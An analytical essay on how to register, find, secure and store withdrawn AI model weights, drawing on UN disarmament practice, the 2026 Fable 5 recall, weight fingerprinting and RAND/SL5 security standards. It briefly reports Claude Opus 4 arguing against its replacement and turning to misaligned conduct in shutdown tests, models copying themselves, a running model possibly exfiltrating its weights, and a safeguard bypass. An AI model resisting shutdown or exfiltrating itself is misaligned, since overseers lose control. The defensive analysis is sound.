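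### Weights as weapons

Model files may resemble the fighters' weapons more than the fighters. Like a file, a rifle has no will, needs only secure storage, and is dangerous mainly because of who might obtain it. The UN has separate guidance for weapons, *4.10 Disarmament* (United Nations, 2020), which divides the work into planning, collection, stockpile management and disposal.

Disarmament teams also choose between static and mobile sites. Fighters bring their weapons to a specially designed static site, or a team travels to the weapons in modified road vehicles. The United Nations considered mobile collection faster and more flexible, and it reduces the movement of armed people and unsafe ammunition. But it requires several teams and is harder to secure than a static site. A static site can also have its own weapons store, which makes the handling of weapons more transparent, though the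 site may become a target. The UN thought that temporary sites might be the smaller security risk when demobilizing fighters, so the case for a vault is stronger if weights are treated as weapons rather than as fighters.

"Mobile" also describes only how the UN collects weapons. The team then takes them to a storage facility or destroys them on the spot, rather than leaving them sealed with their owners. The weapons guidance is thus a precedent for a vault, and for a traveling team that erases files, but hardly for in-place holding. Nepal's locked weapons containers, which stayed beside the fighters for years, are a closer precedent for that.

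The record-keeping carries over well to model weights. When a fighter hands over a weapon, staff record its make, model, calibre and serial number, along with who surrendered it, where and when. They issue a receipt and tag the weapon. Later they record each change of custodian, how the weapon was destroyed and who verified its destruction. A register of weights could similarly list the developer, model version, numerical precision, hash, storage location and each change of custodian.

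The UN advises staff to count stored weapons by type every week and check at least 10 percent of the serial numbers against the database, then to check them all every six months. If each week's 10 percent is a fresh random sample, staff have about a 94 percent chance of discovering within 26 weeks that a rifle has been swapped for another of the same type (1 − 0.9²⁶). A custodian of files could do better, because a computer can check every file's hash each time. The UN also advises staff to disable weapons before transport by removing a part such as the bolt, and to send the ammunition separately. Encrypting a file and sending its key by another route would serve the same purpose.

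Checking a rifle's serial number proves more than checking a file's hash. A serial number identifies one rifle, and if that rifle is in the rack, it isn't anywhere else. Every exact copy of a file has the same hash, so a match doesn't rule out other copies. Verifying destruction has the same problem. The UN wants a third party to monitor the destruction of weapons, and an observer who sees a rifle sawn into pieces knows that it is gone. But if a custodian erases a file in front of an observer, other copies may still exist.

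Some fighters also keep their weapons until the final stages to protect themselves, which is partly why the UN told planners to expect a rush of late arrivals. But a fighter who keeps a rifle hands in one fewer, so staff can look for a shortfall by comparing the total with a survey made beforehand. A count of model files would not show whether a developer had kept any models, because the developer can copy every file on the list before handing it in.

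Some of the UN's disposal rules also apply differently to weights. The UN prefers to destroy weapons and to keep the storage period as short as possible, partly because destruction usually costs less than guarding weapons properly. That argument is weak for weights, which are cheap to store and very expensive to replace. The UN's other reason is that nobody can steal or resell a destroyed weapon, which is true of weights only if no other copy exists. The UN's ban on buying weapons back applies more strongly to weights. Buyback schemes have fed the arms trade, and a developer that took money for a model could keep a copy and give up nothing.

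The UN insists on voluntary disarmament because taking weapons by force can leave one side exposed and restart the violence. A government that confiscated models only from its own developers might similarly worry about foreign rivals, and it would have little way to check which models those rivals still had.

Nuclear arms inspectors rely heavily on physical evidence. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they could use radiation detectors that distinguished types of missile by the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where nobody has a comparable way to detect potential harm in advance. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) includes the related objection that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

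*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead compares AI chips to uranium and plutonium, because chips are physical objects that governments can control directly. This is probably the better match. A hidden copy of a large model is of little use without the chips to run it, so controlling chips could limit the damage from unregistered copies.

### When somebody runs a stored model

Once somebody loads the weights onto suitable chips, the model can act through whatever tools and connections it has, and some of the UN's concerns about people apply again. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario ruled those out, Anthropic found that the model's aversion to shutdown led to "concerning misaligned behaviors".

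Anthropic has also reported unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. The company's experiments suggest that small models may be able to copy themselves onto devices such as Android TVs and smart ovens within months. These findings may understate the risk from a custodian's collection, which could include models withdrawn because they behaved badly.

A custodian might load a model to test whether the file still works or to prepare the model for release. Running a model requires safeguards that storage alone does not, such as limits on network access, monitoring of the model's actions and a reliable way to stop it. The UN's worries about people leaving a camp, or outsiders reaching them, become relevant again because a running model might try to send its own weights elsewhere or persuade someone to do it.

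A vault that only stores files doesn't need AI chips or an outside connection. If staff also run models there, they bring in the equipment that makes a stolen or escaped copy useful. A developer already has that equipment, so holding the weights in place makes both authorized tests and secret use easier. Colombia's program kept weapons at separate locations from the fighters' camps, and a custodian could similarly store weights in one place and run them in another.

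## Deciding which models to hold and finding every copy

UN staff begin a demobilization by deciding who counts as a fighter. A custodian of withdrawn models must similarly decide which models to hold, because developers withdraw them for different reasons. They retire most of them to make way for newer ones, but in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to recall two. Other models never go on sale because their developers doubt that they are safe.

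### Routine retirement

Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it ended access on November 30, fourteen months after the model came out. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for exactly one year, until August 5. Claude Opus 4.5 is next, on January 22, 2027.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a similar pace across the industry, using weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Developers announced a version's retirement after a median of 11 months and stopped serving it after 16. By the time of the announcement, the version was earning about a fortieth of its peak share of revenue. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so large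 companies with tested systems probably abandon old models more slowly.

Weights don't wear out, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out, so a thief who stole a retired model would get the same model that people were paying for a year earlier. But Anthropic alone has retired about ten versions a year since late 2024, and the staff of a vault that accepted every retired model from every developer would spend most of their effort guarding files that few people want to steal.

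### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The company said hundreds of millions of people had been using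 the recalled model.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that the bypass was minor. When it tested less capable models, including some from other companies, many found the same vulnerabilities and all could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it did name the models it tested.

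The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs an export license. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly for computer chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter required Anthropic to get a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

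The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic said customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services would get the model back as quickly as possible.

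Much less is known about what happened to the weights. In its two statements, Anthropic described access but did not mention moving, sealing or deleting weights. It almost certainly kept them throughout, since it could restore service within a day. Somebody was probably also running the model during the suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks harmful requests) and measured how well it stopped the reported bypass, and government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards.

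Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic never leave US territory. This general claim may be too strong. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon runs a separate account for each model provider in every region where it offers its Bedrock service, and makes a "deep copy" of the provider's "inference and training software" into those accounts. Some of those regions are abroad. However, the document doesn't explicitly mention weights, and AWS may not offer every model in every region. An outsider can't tell from this how many sites held the Mythos weights in June, or in which countries.

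The order would also have complicated a custodian's work. A user who sends a prompt never sees the weights, so it is doubtful that ordinary use counts as an export. Handing the weights to a foreign national probably does count as one, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Until June 26, a foreign inspector would therefore probably have needed a license to open the files. Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom may have known where the backups were, would probably have needed one too.

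### Models that companies hold back

On November 24, 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios about models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

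Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The anonymous sources described a debate, not a decision to shelve any particular model.

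An internal model may still be in use. Mills said that one of Anthropic's mathematicians had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased research model. A custodian can't seal a model that researchers use every day unless the developer first agrees to stop using it, or to keep one monitored working copy and hand over the rest.

### Which models need special custody

Withdrawn weights should be guarded according to whether someone with the files could do serious harm that they couldn't do with a model anyone can download, rather than according to why the model was withdrawn. By that standard, most retired models need only ordinary company security and an entry in a register. A model that needs stronger security now may not need it later, because freely available models keep improving and eventually catch up.

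A few routine retirements will still fail the test. Anthropic marked Claude Mythos Preview as deprecated on June 9, 2026, without setting a retirement date. When the company introduced Mythos, it argued that the model was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Once Mythos is retired, the company's schedule will list it like any other retired model.

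The custodian has to assess a model's weights separately from the product built on them. Several of Fable 5's safeguards, for example, are classifiers that run alongside the model, so a thief who copied only the weights would not have them. The thief would have the model underlying Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above every other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. These weights would therefore merit special custody during a recall even if Anthropic was right that the bypass was trivial.

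The case for holding a model is strongest when its developer has withheld it as unsafe, because the developer doubts its own ability to control the model and nothing comparable is on the market.

### Where the copies are

Once a model qualifies, the custodian needs a list of every copy. Developers make several kinds of copies for good reasons, and the people who know about each kind often work in different departments or companies.

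| Copy | Why it exists | Who can lead inspectors to it | Does the original file's hash match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production servers | To answer users' requests | The developer's operations staff | Only if the servers store the file unchanged |
| Cloud partners | To sell the model through another company | The partner's staff | Only if the partner stores it unchanged |
| Backups | To recover from a failure | Storage administrators | Yes, once somebody decrypts and unpacks it |
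| Training checkpoints | To restart training after a crash | Training engineers | No |
| Compressed versions | To run the model more cheaply | Engineers who run the service | No |
| Fine-tuned descendants | To build special products or run experiments | Research and product teams | No |

Copies held by cloud partners are especially hard to inspect because the developer may be unable to give inspectors access to them. Anthropic sells Claude through six services, and its partners operate two of them, Amazon Bedrock and a version managed by Google. According to AWS, the model's provider has no access to the Bedrock accounts that hold Amazon's copy. A team that visited only Anthropic would have to rely on what it was told about the contents of those accounts.

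Training checkpoints are easy to overlook and may be the worst copies to miss. A training program saves the weights at intervals so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. A late checkpoint can be nearly as capable as the finished model, and one saved before safety training may refuse very few harmful requests.

Engineers can fine-tune a model by training a small add-on file instead of changing the main weights. The add-on is useless without the original model, so an inspector who finds one has a reason to look for a copy of the original nearby.

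A developer's own register of its files has the same weakness as Renamo's membership list in Mozambique, because anything left out may never be counted. Inspectors need to compare the register with records from other sources, such as cloud bills, network logs and purchase orders for storage. They can also question engineers about past events, much as UN screening staff ask candidates where particular battles took place. An engineer who explains how the company recovered from a failed training run will usually have to mention where it kept the checkpoints.

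Biometric registration is a less exact parallel to hashing model weights. When staff at Maloum in the Central African Republic record a fighter's biometric data, they link the entry to one person, so a second match means that somebody is trying to register twice. A custodian of model weights, however, is searching for matches, because the same hash from two storage systems means there is a second copy.

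### What a hash misses

Inspectors can use hashes to find exact copies quickly and with practically no false matches. They compute the hash of the known file and compare it with the hash of every large file on the developer's systems. But this method can't identify near copies. Changing a single bit of a file changes about half of the bits in its SHA-256 hash, so the hashes of two nearly identical models differ as much as those of two unrelated files.

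An altered copy can be as dangerous as the original, and the alteration can be innocent. Saving the weights at lower precision, fine-tuning them for a day or splitting one file into several changes the hash. Encrypting a backup also changes it, so inspectors need the key before they can compare anything. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) lists this sensitivity to alteration as the main limitation of using hashes to trace where a model came from.

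### Fingerprints for altered copies

Researchers have been working on fingerprints that survive compression and further training. Most of these fingerprints rely on patterns in the weights that such changes leave largely intact.

Thakur and Khoury multiply the matrices that carry data into and out of each block of a network, which gives a square matrix M with d rows. Training tends to push every network of this type toward a strong diagonal in M, so a strong diagonal isn't evidence that two models are related. They remove this shared part by computing R = M − (tr(M)/d)·I, where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix, and compare the two models' R matrices block by block. An average similarity near 1 indicates a common ancestor, while independent models score near 0.

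In a test on 45 pairs of small language models, the method scored every related pair higher than every unrelated one. It also correctly separated three public models descended from Llama 2 from seven that only shared its design. It requires two models with the same number and width of layers, and it doesn't show which came first. The small models had about 30 million weights each, and Kimi K3 has more than 90,000 times as many.

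Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a tool that samples a model's weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a file of about 15 gigabytes. It identified the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and reported no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. These results are excellent, but the samples are small. If the trials were independent, the false-match rate could still be as high as almost 3 percent and the detection rate as low as about 80 percent (both at 95 percent confidence).

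The tool reports a match only at a probability of 0.90 or more, because its makers consider a false accusation worse than a missed relative. A custodian should worry more about missed copies, since one may defeat the whole arrangement, while a false lead takes an inspector an afternoon to check. It seems a custodian could lower the threshold, because the highest-scoring unrelated pair in the test reached 0.66 and the lowest-scoring true parent reached 0.94.

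Somebody can also disguise a model by reordering the network's internal units and making matching changes elsewhere, which leaves its answers practically the same. This defeats three of the four signals that Bin Adil and Aamir use. Some fingerprints withstand it, including the one in *SELF* (2025), which consists of singular values and eigenvalues that stay the same when the units are reordered. Reordering a model of 1.3 billion weights moved the fingerprint by 0.005, on a scale where *SELF* treats anything below 24 as a sign that two models are related. Severe compression had a much larger effect. A version of Llama 2 cut from 7 billion weights to 1.3 billion scored 23.25, just inside the limit.

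Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on the old one's answers, because the new model does not reuse the old one's weights. It is probably better to treat the new model as a separate model, which its owner must register if it is dangerous enough, than to widen the definition of "copy" to include it.

Inspectors who can't open the files have to judge a model by its answers, which works much less well. In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) put small typing errors into prompts and compared how two models' answers changed, using 200 answers from each model. On a benchmark with 149 target models, they found 40.3 percent of the related models at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. That was the best result among the methods they compared that need neither special training nor access to a model's internals. REEF, an older method that does use the internals,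 found 63.4 percent at the same false-alarm rate.

Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena reported better figures in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). With 3,000 prompts per model, their test found 80 to 90 percent of related models, and 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks differ and the share of correct matches depends on how many related models are in the pool.

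In a real search, few models would descend from the one inspectors want. Suppose that inspectors screen 10,000 models and 20 are descendants. At the rates Han and colleagues measured, the inspectors would find about 8 of the 20 and get about 100 false alarms. If they can open the files, they can check all of the roughly 108 flagged models with a fingerprint based on weights. From outside, they can only send more queries, which works only for copies that someone is running.

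### Estimating how many copies remain

Even a thorough search will miss some copies, but inspectors can estimate how many by searching twice and comparing what each search finds. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that one team scans storage systems and finds 40 copies of a model. Another team works separately from bills, logs and interviews and finds 30, of which 24 are also on the first team's list. The second team therefore found 24 of the first team's 40 copies, or 60 percent. If it found 60 percent of all copies, its 30 imply a total of 50:

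(40 × 30) ÷ 24 = 50

The teams have found 46 different copies between them (40 + 30 − 24), so about 4 remain. This estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are small. By a standard calculation, the upper end of the 95 percent range is about 55 copies, which would leave 9 unfound.

The calculation works only if the two searches are independent and every copy is about equally likely to be found. If both teams start from the developer's register, they will tend to find the same files and miss the same ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Copies that are hard for either team to find, such as one on an old drive in a cupboard, also make the estimate too low, but by less.

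The method cannot account for copies deliberately hidden from both teams. Suppose the developer has put ten more copies on disconnected drives that neither team can reach. The teams still find 40 and 30 copies, with 24 in common, and still estimate that 4 are missing, when the real number is 14. A developer could even lower the estimate by planting copies where both teams will look. With 20 such decoys, the teams would find 60 and 50, with 44 in common, and the estimate of missing copies would fall from 4 to about 2.

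The estimate can help a developer that has lost track of its own files, and a high number gives a custodian reason to keep looking. A low number isn't evidence that the developer is honest. To find hidden copies, inspectors depend on people who know about them and on records that the developer doesn't control.

### Why the search favors visiting teams

A vault controls only the copies that reach it, so somebody has to look for the others under either design. The people, logs and storage systems that could reveal them are on the premises of the developer and its cloud partners.

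Visiting inspectors can also do much of this work without taking the model away. A modelDNA fingerprint is about 1.5 megabytes, so a team could carry it from site to site and compare it with the files they find. Sending every suspicious file to a center for analysis would create more copies of the model the custodian is trying to contain.

Speed also matters in a recall. Fable 5 was back in nineteen days. In that time, a team could have listed the known copies and sealed some of them, but a custodian would hardly have finished negotiating the transfer to a vault.

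Visiting teams create a security risk because inspectors need wide access to a company's systems, and their finished register would show a thief where to find the model. The register therefore needs protection almost as strict as the weights. This risk is one of several reasons companies will resist letting outsiders in. A vault also needs the register, because its staff must know which deliveries to expect and which copies someone must erase at the original sites after the files arrive.

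## Storing the files in one vault or leaving them in place

When the search ends, the custodian has a list of copies and must decide which to erase and where to keep the rest. No vault for withdrawn models appears to exist yet. The closest thing to a plan for one is a draft security standard for AI companies, written mainly for models in daily use.

### A vault built to the draft SL5 standard

In its 2024 report, RAND defined five levels of protection for model weights. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is developing detailed requirements for SL5. It published its first draft, version 0.1, in March 2026 as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). In the draft, the task force assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts,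 several years, a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state.

Thiergart and colleagues would put all work on protected models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. The network can cover several buildings. It contains smaller zones called Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and the computers that use them directly. Each enclave must be in a single facility. A company can have several enclaves but may not link them by network.

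Some data has to leave an enclave because researchers elsewhere on the network need the model's answers. Hardware on the boundary limits how fast data can leave. The company sets the limit so low that copying the weights would take impractically long, even if nobody noticed the attempt. This works only if the weights are much larger than the answers. Staff must use encrypted drives or other physical media to move anything too large to send within the limit.

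The building rules come from US government specifications for rooms where intelligence staff handle secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Each entrance has two interlocking doors so an intruder can't slip in behind an authorized person. Spies can sometimes reconstruct data from a machine's stray radio signals, so shielded racks cut those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and staff with the highest of five clearance levels must escort everyone else. The response to an alarm may take up to 5 minutes if protected material is out in the open, and up to 15 minutes if it is in approved safes in an unoccupied room.

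The SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has changed little since March. As updated on June 4, it is still version 0.1, with 43 controls. Its *Security Architecture Overview* has the same air gap, enclaves and bandwidth cap, and the alarm times are also unchanged. The Task Force is still unsure whether companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help, and it doesn't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between enclaves against a capable state.

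### What files at rest can do without

Much of the draft covers how to protect models while they run. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips whose memory the host computer can't read, encrypted links between chips, and protection against physical tampering. They acknowledge that current commercial chips fall short and that manufacturers need years to add such features. These measures are unnecessary for a file on an unplugged drive, and a custodian can keep the drive off any network instead of working out a bandwidth cap.

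| Requirement in the draft | Model in use | File on an unplugged drive |
|---|---|---|
| No outside network | Needed | Needed, and no inside network either |
| Cap on outgoing data | Needed | Unnecessary without a cable |
| Secure AI chips | Needed | Only if staff run the model |
| Screening of incoming data | Needed | Only when staff connect other media |
| Shielding against stray signals | Needed | Only while staff read the drive |
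| Two-person presence, escorts and logs | Needed | Needed |
| Alarm response | Probably 5 minutes | 15 minutes if the drive is in an approved safe |

Withdrawal removes the hardest part of securing weights, which is protecting them while they serve users. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that no one could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products. It wanted companies to keep weights completely offline except where they were serving users. Withdrawn weights can all stay offline, so a custodian could probably build a store for them that comes close to SL5 before any company can run a model at that level.

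The doubts about vetting would remain, and they matter more in a small store where a few people can open everything. A drive holding a whole model fits in a coat pocket, so a 15-minute response is fast enough only if the safe can keep an intruder out for longer than that.

### Leaving the files with the developer or cloud company

Holding the weights in place relies on whatever security the company already has. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, February 2026) describes good current practice for a custodian to consult. One part of the guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, advises developers to keep weights on secure servers and off local devices, encrypt them in hardware, and give access only to staff whose roles require it. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists broader protections, such as guards, badges, biometric checks and cameras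 at a company's own site, and multifactor logins and continuous monitoring for cloud storage.

Some of this advice needs adjusting for files that may sit untouched for years, because RAND's guide covers an AI system's design, development, deployment and operation but has no stage for a model that has left service. RAND recommends keeping logs of who entered the building for 90 days. A team that visited twice a year would find about half of the period since its last visit missing, so it would have to come every three months or persuade the company to keep its logs for longer. RAND also recommends backups that nobody can alter, chiefly to protect logs. If the weights are in such a backup, the company may be unable to delete them, and the custodian would have to rely on destroying the key.

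RAND's older report is stricter about the number of copies. It warns that thieves can still get a careful company's weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. At its second security level, RAND asks companies to move all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. At the third, researchers cannot make their own copies, and only 20 people in the company can make copies at all. Each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. A developer that followed this advice from 2024 would already have much of the register that a custodian needs.

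Cloud companies have more trouble meeting RAND's higher security levels. RAND accepted ordinary cloud data centers at the second level, but at the third it required machines not shared with other customers. It suspected that standard cloud services could not meet the fourth, because that level requires at least a separate room for the customer's hardware.

At that fourth level, RAND also barred third parties from the weights and the protected area around them. Visiting inspectors are third parties, so keeping the weights in place at a well-protected site would need an exception. The escort rule in the SL5 draft could provide one, since it lets uncleared visitors in if cleared staff accompany them and log everything they do. However, the company being inspected would then supervise the inspectors.

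### What developers say about their own security

Anthropic grades its security on its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), which has different steps from RAND's. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that one of these measures limits outbound traffic to stop anyone from taking the complete weights. The bandwidth cap in the SL5 draft is based on the same idea.

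Eight days before that announcement, Anthropic had narrowed what its ASL-3 security standard covers. The revised standard excluded sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, whether under pressure or by choice. The earlier version had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change matters a good deal for retired models left in place, because sophisticated insiders are the people who could find and copy them.

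Anthropic later added a requirement to protect against insiders while keeping its ASL-3 measures, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It also recommended RAND's SL4 and said the whole industry should guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. That recommendation is not a claim that Anthropic has reached SL4. The collection has also become more valuable since then. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

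RAND has written that most leading developers might already follow the practices in its lower security levels. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, but that doesn't commit either company to it, and the task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. A custodian who leaves files in place in 2026 can probably count on protection against ordinary criminals, but it would be rash to expect it against the most capable states.

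### The chance of theft

Nobody knows how likely a thief is to steal weights from a given site in a given year. In 2024 RAND counted one leak of a leading model and arguably a second, citing reports about Meta and Mistral. That is far too few to estimate a rate. The calculations below use an invented risk of 1 percent a year at each site so that the designs can be compared fairly.

A thief needs only one copy. If a model is at n sites, each with an independent yearly risk p, the chance that somebody steals it within a year is

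1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 percent, the yearly risk is 2.97 percent for three sites and 9.6 percent for ten. A single site has the same 9.6 percent risk over ten years. Erasing nine of ten copies would cut the yearly risk by almost nine-tenths, and a visiting team can have this done without moving any files. Much of the benefit people might expect from a vault comes from having fewer copies.

The comparison changes when there are 20 different models and only one copy of each. If each location has a 1 percent risk of loss a year, the expected loss is 0.2 models a year (20 × 0.01), whether the models are all in one vault or at 20 separate sites. But with the vault, there is a 1 percent chance of losing all 20 in a year and otherwise none are lost. With separate sites, there is an 18.2 percent chance of losing at least one and practically no chance of losing all 20.

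A vault reduces the expected number of stolen models only if its risk of theft is lower than the average risk at the sites it replaces. This is hard to achieve, because stealing 20 models justifies much more effort than stealing one. If the vault, as a known target, attracted five times as many serious attempts as the average site, each attempt would have to be less than a fifth as likely to succeed.

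The number of stolen models may be the wrong measure, however. If a thief could do the worst possible damage with any one of the 20, the custodian should care about the chance of losing at least one, which is 1 percent for the vault and 18.2 percent for the separate sites. If each additional model added the same amount of harm, the expected harm would again be equal for the two designs. Models that deserve special custody are probably closer to the first case, because a thief would mostly want the strongest model and have less use for its weaker predecessors. That favors the vault, but only for a small collection of dangerous models.

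Real sites aren't independent either. Two data centers that use the same software can have the same flaw, and one administrator's stolen password may open both. For copies of a single model, this makes the combined chance of theft lower than the formula gives. If the sites hold different models, one break-in can expose several of them, much as it could in a vault. A developer that keeps all its retired models on one storage system has already concentrated the risk, so moving them to a vault mainly changes who guards them and how well.

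Storing a model in a vault is worse than doing nothing if the original stays where it was. If the vault has a 0.2 percent annual risk of theft and the developer's forgotten copy has a 1 percent risk, the combined risk is about 1.2 percent a year, compared with 1 percent if the custodian had left the model alone.

### How many spare copies to keep

Fire, flood, a failed drive or a clerical mistake can destroy the last copy of a model. Keeping more copies lowers this risk but raises the risk of theft. Suppose each copy also has a 1 percent yearly chance of accidental loss, independent of the others, and is kept at its own site.

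| Copies | Chance that a thief gets the model | Chance that accidents destroy every copy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 9.6% | Practically zero |

The second copy raises the chance of theft by 0.99 percentage points and lowers the chance of loss by the same amount. It is therefore worth having if losing the model permanently would be at least as bad as having it stolen. That may be true of a harmless old model that researchers or former users care about, but hardly of one whose developer withheld it as unsafe.

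A third copy adds almost as much theft risk as the second but barely reduces the risk of accidental loss, which is already very small with two copies. It would make sense only if losing the model were about a hundred times as bad as having it stolen. Under these assumptions, a custodian should seldom keep a withdrawn model at more than two sites.

Spare drives at the same site are a cheaper safeguard. They protect against a broken drive but not a fire. If they are in the same safe, they add little to the risk of theft, because a thief who gets one probably gets them all. A vault has the advantage of keeping several drives per model under one set of guards, though a developer with a good safe can do the same.

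Encryption adds another way to lose a model, because the weights are unusable without the key. For its highest security level, RAND recommended having no way to recover a lost key, so that nobody could trick or bribe the recovery staff. The risk of losing the key is one reason to divide keys among several people.

### How long a theft over the network would take

A thief who breaks in electronically still has to copy the file out, which takes as long as the file's size in bits divided by the connection speed. One terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 93 days at 1 megabit per second and 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would take about 144 days or 3.5 hours. Guards who check traffic once a week would have many chances to catch a theft at the slower speed but might miss one at the faster speed.

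Compression shortens these times. In 2024, RAND advised companies to assume that the part worth stealing is at least ten times smaller than the full file, and to set their limits accordingly. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), however, note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that weights compress less well than text. They also note that a cap on outgoing data limits theft by any network route, including those the defenders haven't thought of.

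At RAND's fourth security level, a year's outgoing traffic should total no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights. At the fifth, no more than 50 gigabytes a month should leave the isolated network by any means. For a model as compact as Kimi K3, that monthly allowance would let a thief take the whole file in 31 months, or in about three if the thief needed only a tenth of it. A fixed allowance in gigabytes therefore protects large models much better than compact ones. The fifth level also includes all the rules of the fourth, so the 5 percent limit, or 78 gigabytes a year for Kimi K3, would still apply to network connections.

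Long storage also gives a thief more time. A connection limit of 1 megabit per second may be enough for a model that a company will replace within a year, but over ten years that connection can carry 39 terabytes. To keep leakage over ten years below 5 percent of Kimi K3's weights, the custodian would have to limit the connection to about 2 kilobits per second.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they didn't work and got in the way of legitimate users. The concern about legitimate users doesn't apply to withdrawn weights, because a stored file has no legitimate traffic, so the obvious limit is zero.

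A custodian can take a model offline without moving it to a central vault. A visiting team could watch the company copy the model to an encrypted drive, lock the drive in a safe in the same building, and erase every known online copy. This would provide most of a vault's protection against theft over a network. The company's own staff could still get into the building, so the safe would need a lock that they can't open alone.

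### Moving the files to a vault

Transport is the one point at which a vault clearly adds risk. Until the move, the file is behind whatever walls the developer has. During it, a second copy is on the road, and the original can't safely be erased until the new copy has arrived intact. A careful transfer would go roughly like this:

1. Two people at the developer's site encrypt the file, compute its hash and write both to the record along with the drive's serial number.
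2. A courier team takes the drive, and somebody else sends the key by a different route.
3. Staff at the vault check the serial number and the hash before they sign for the drive.
4. Only then does the developer erase its own copies, with inspectors watching.

If the developer erases its copy too early and the drive turns out to be faulty, the model may be gone. If it erases its copy late or not at all, the custodian has paid for a vault and increased the number of copies.

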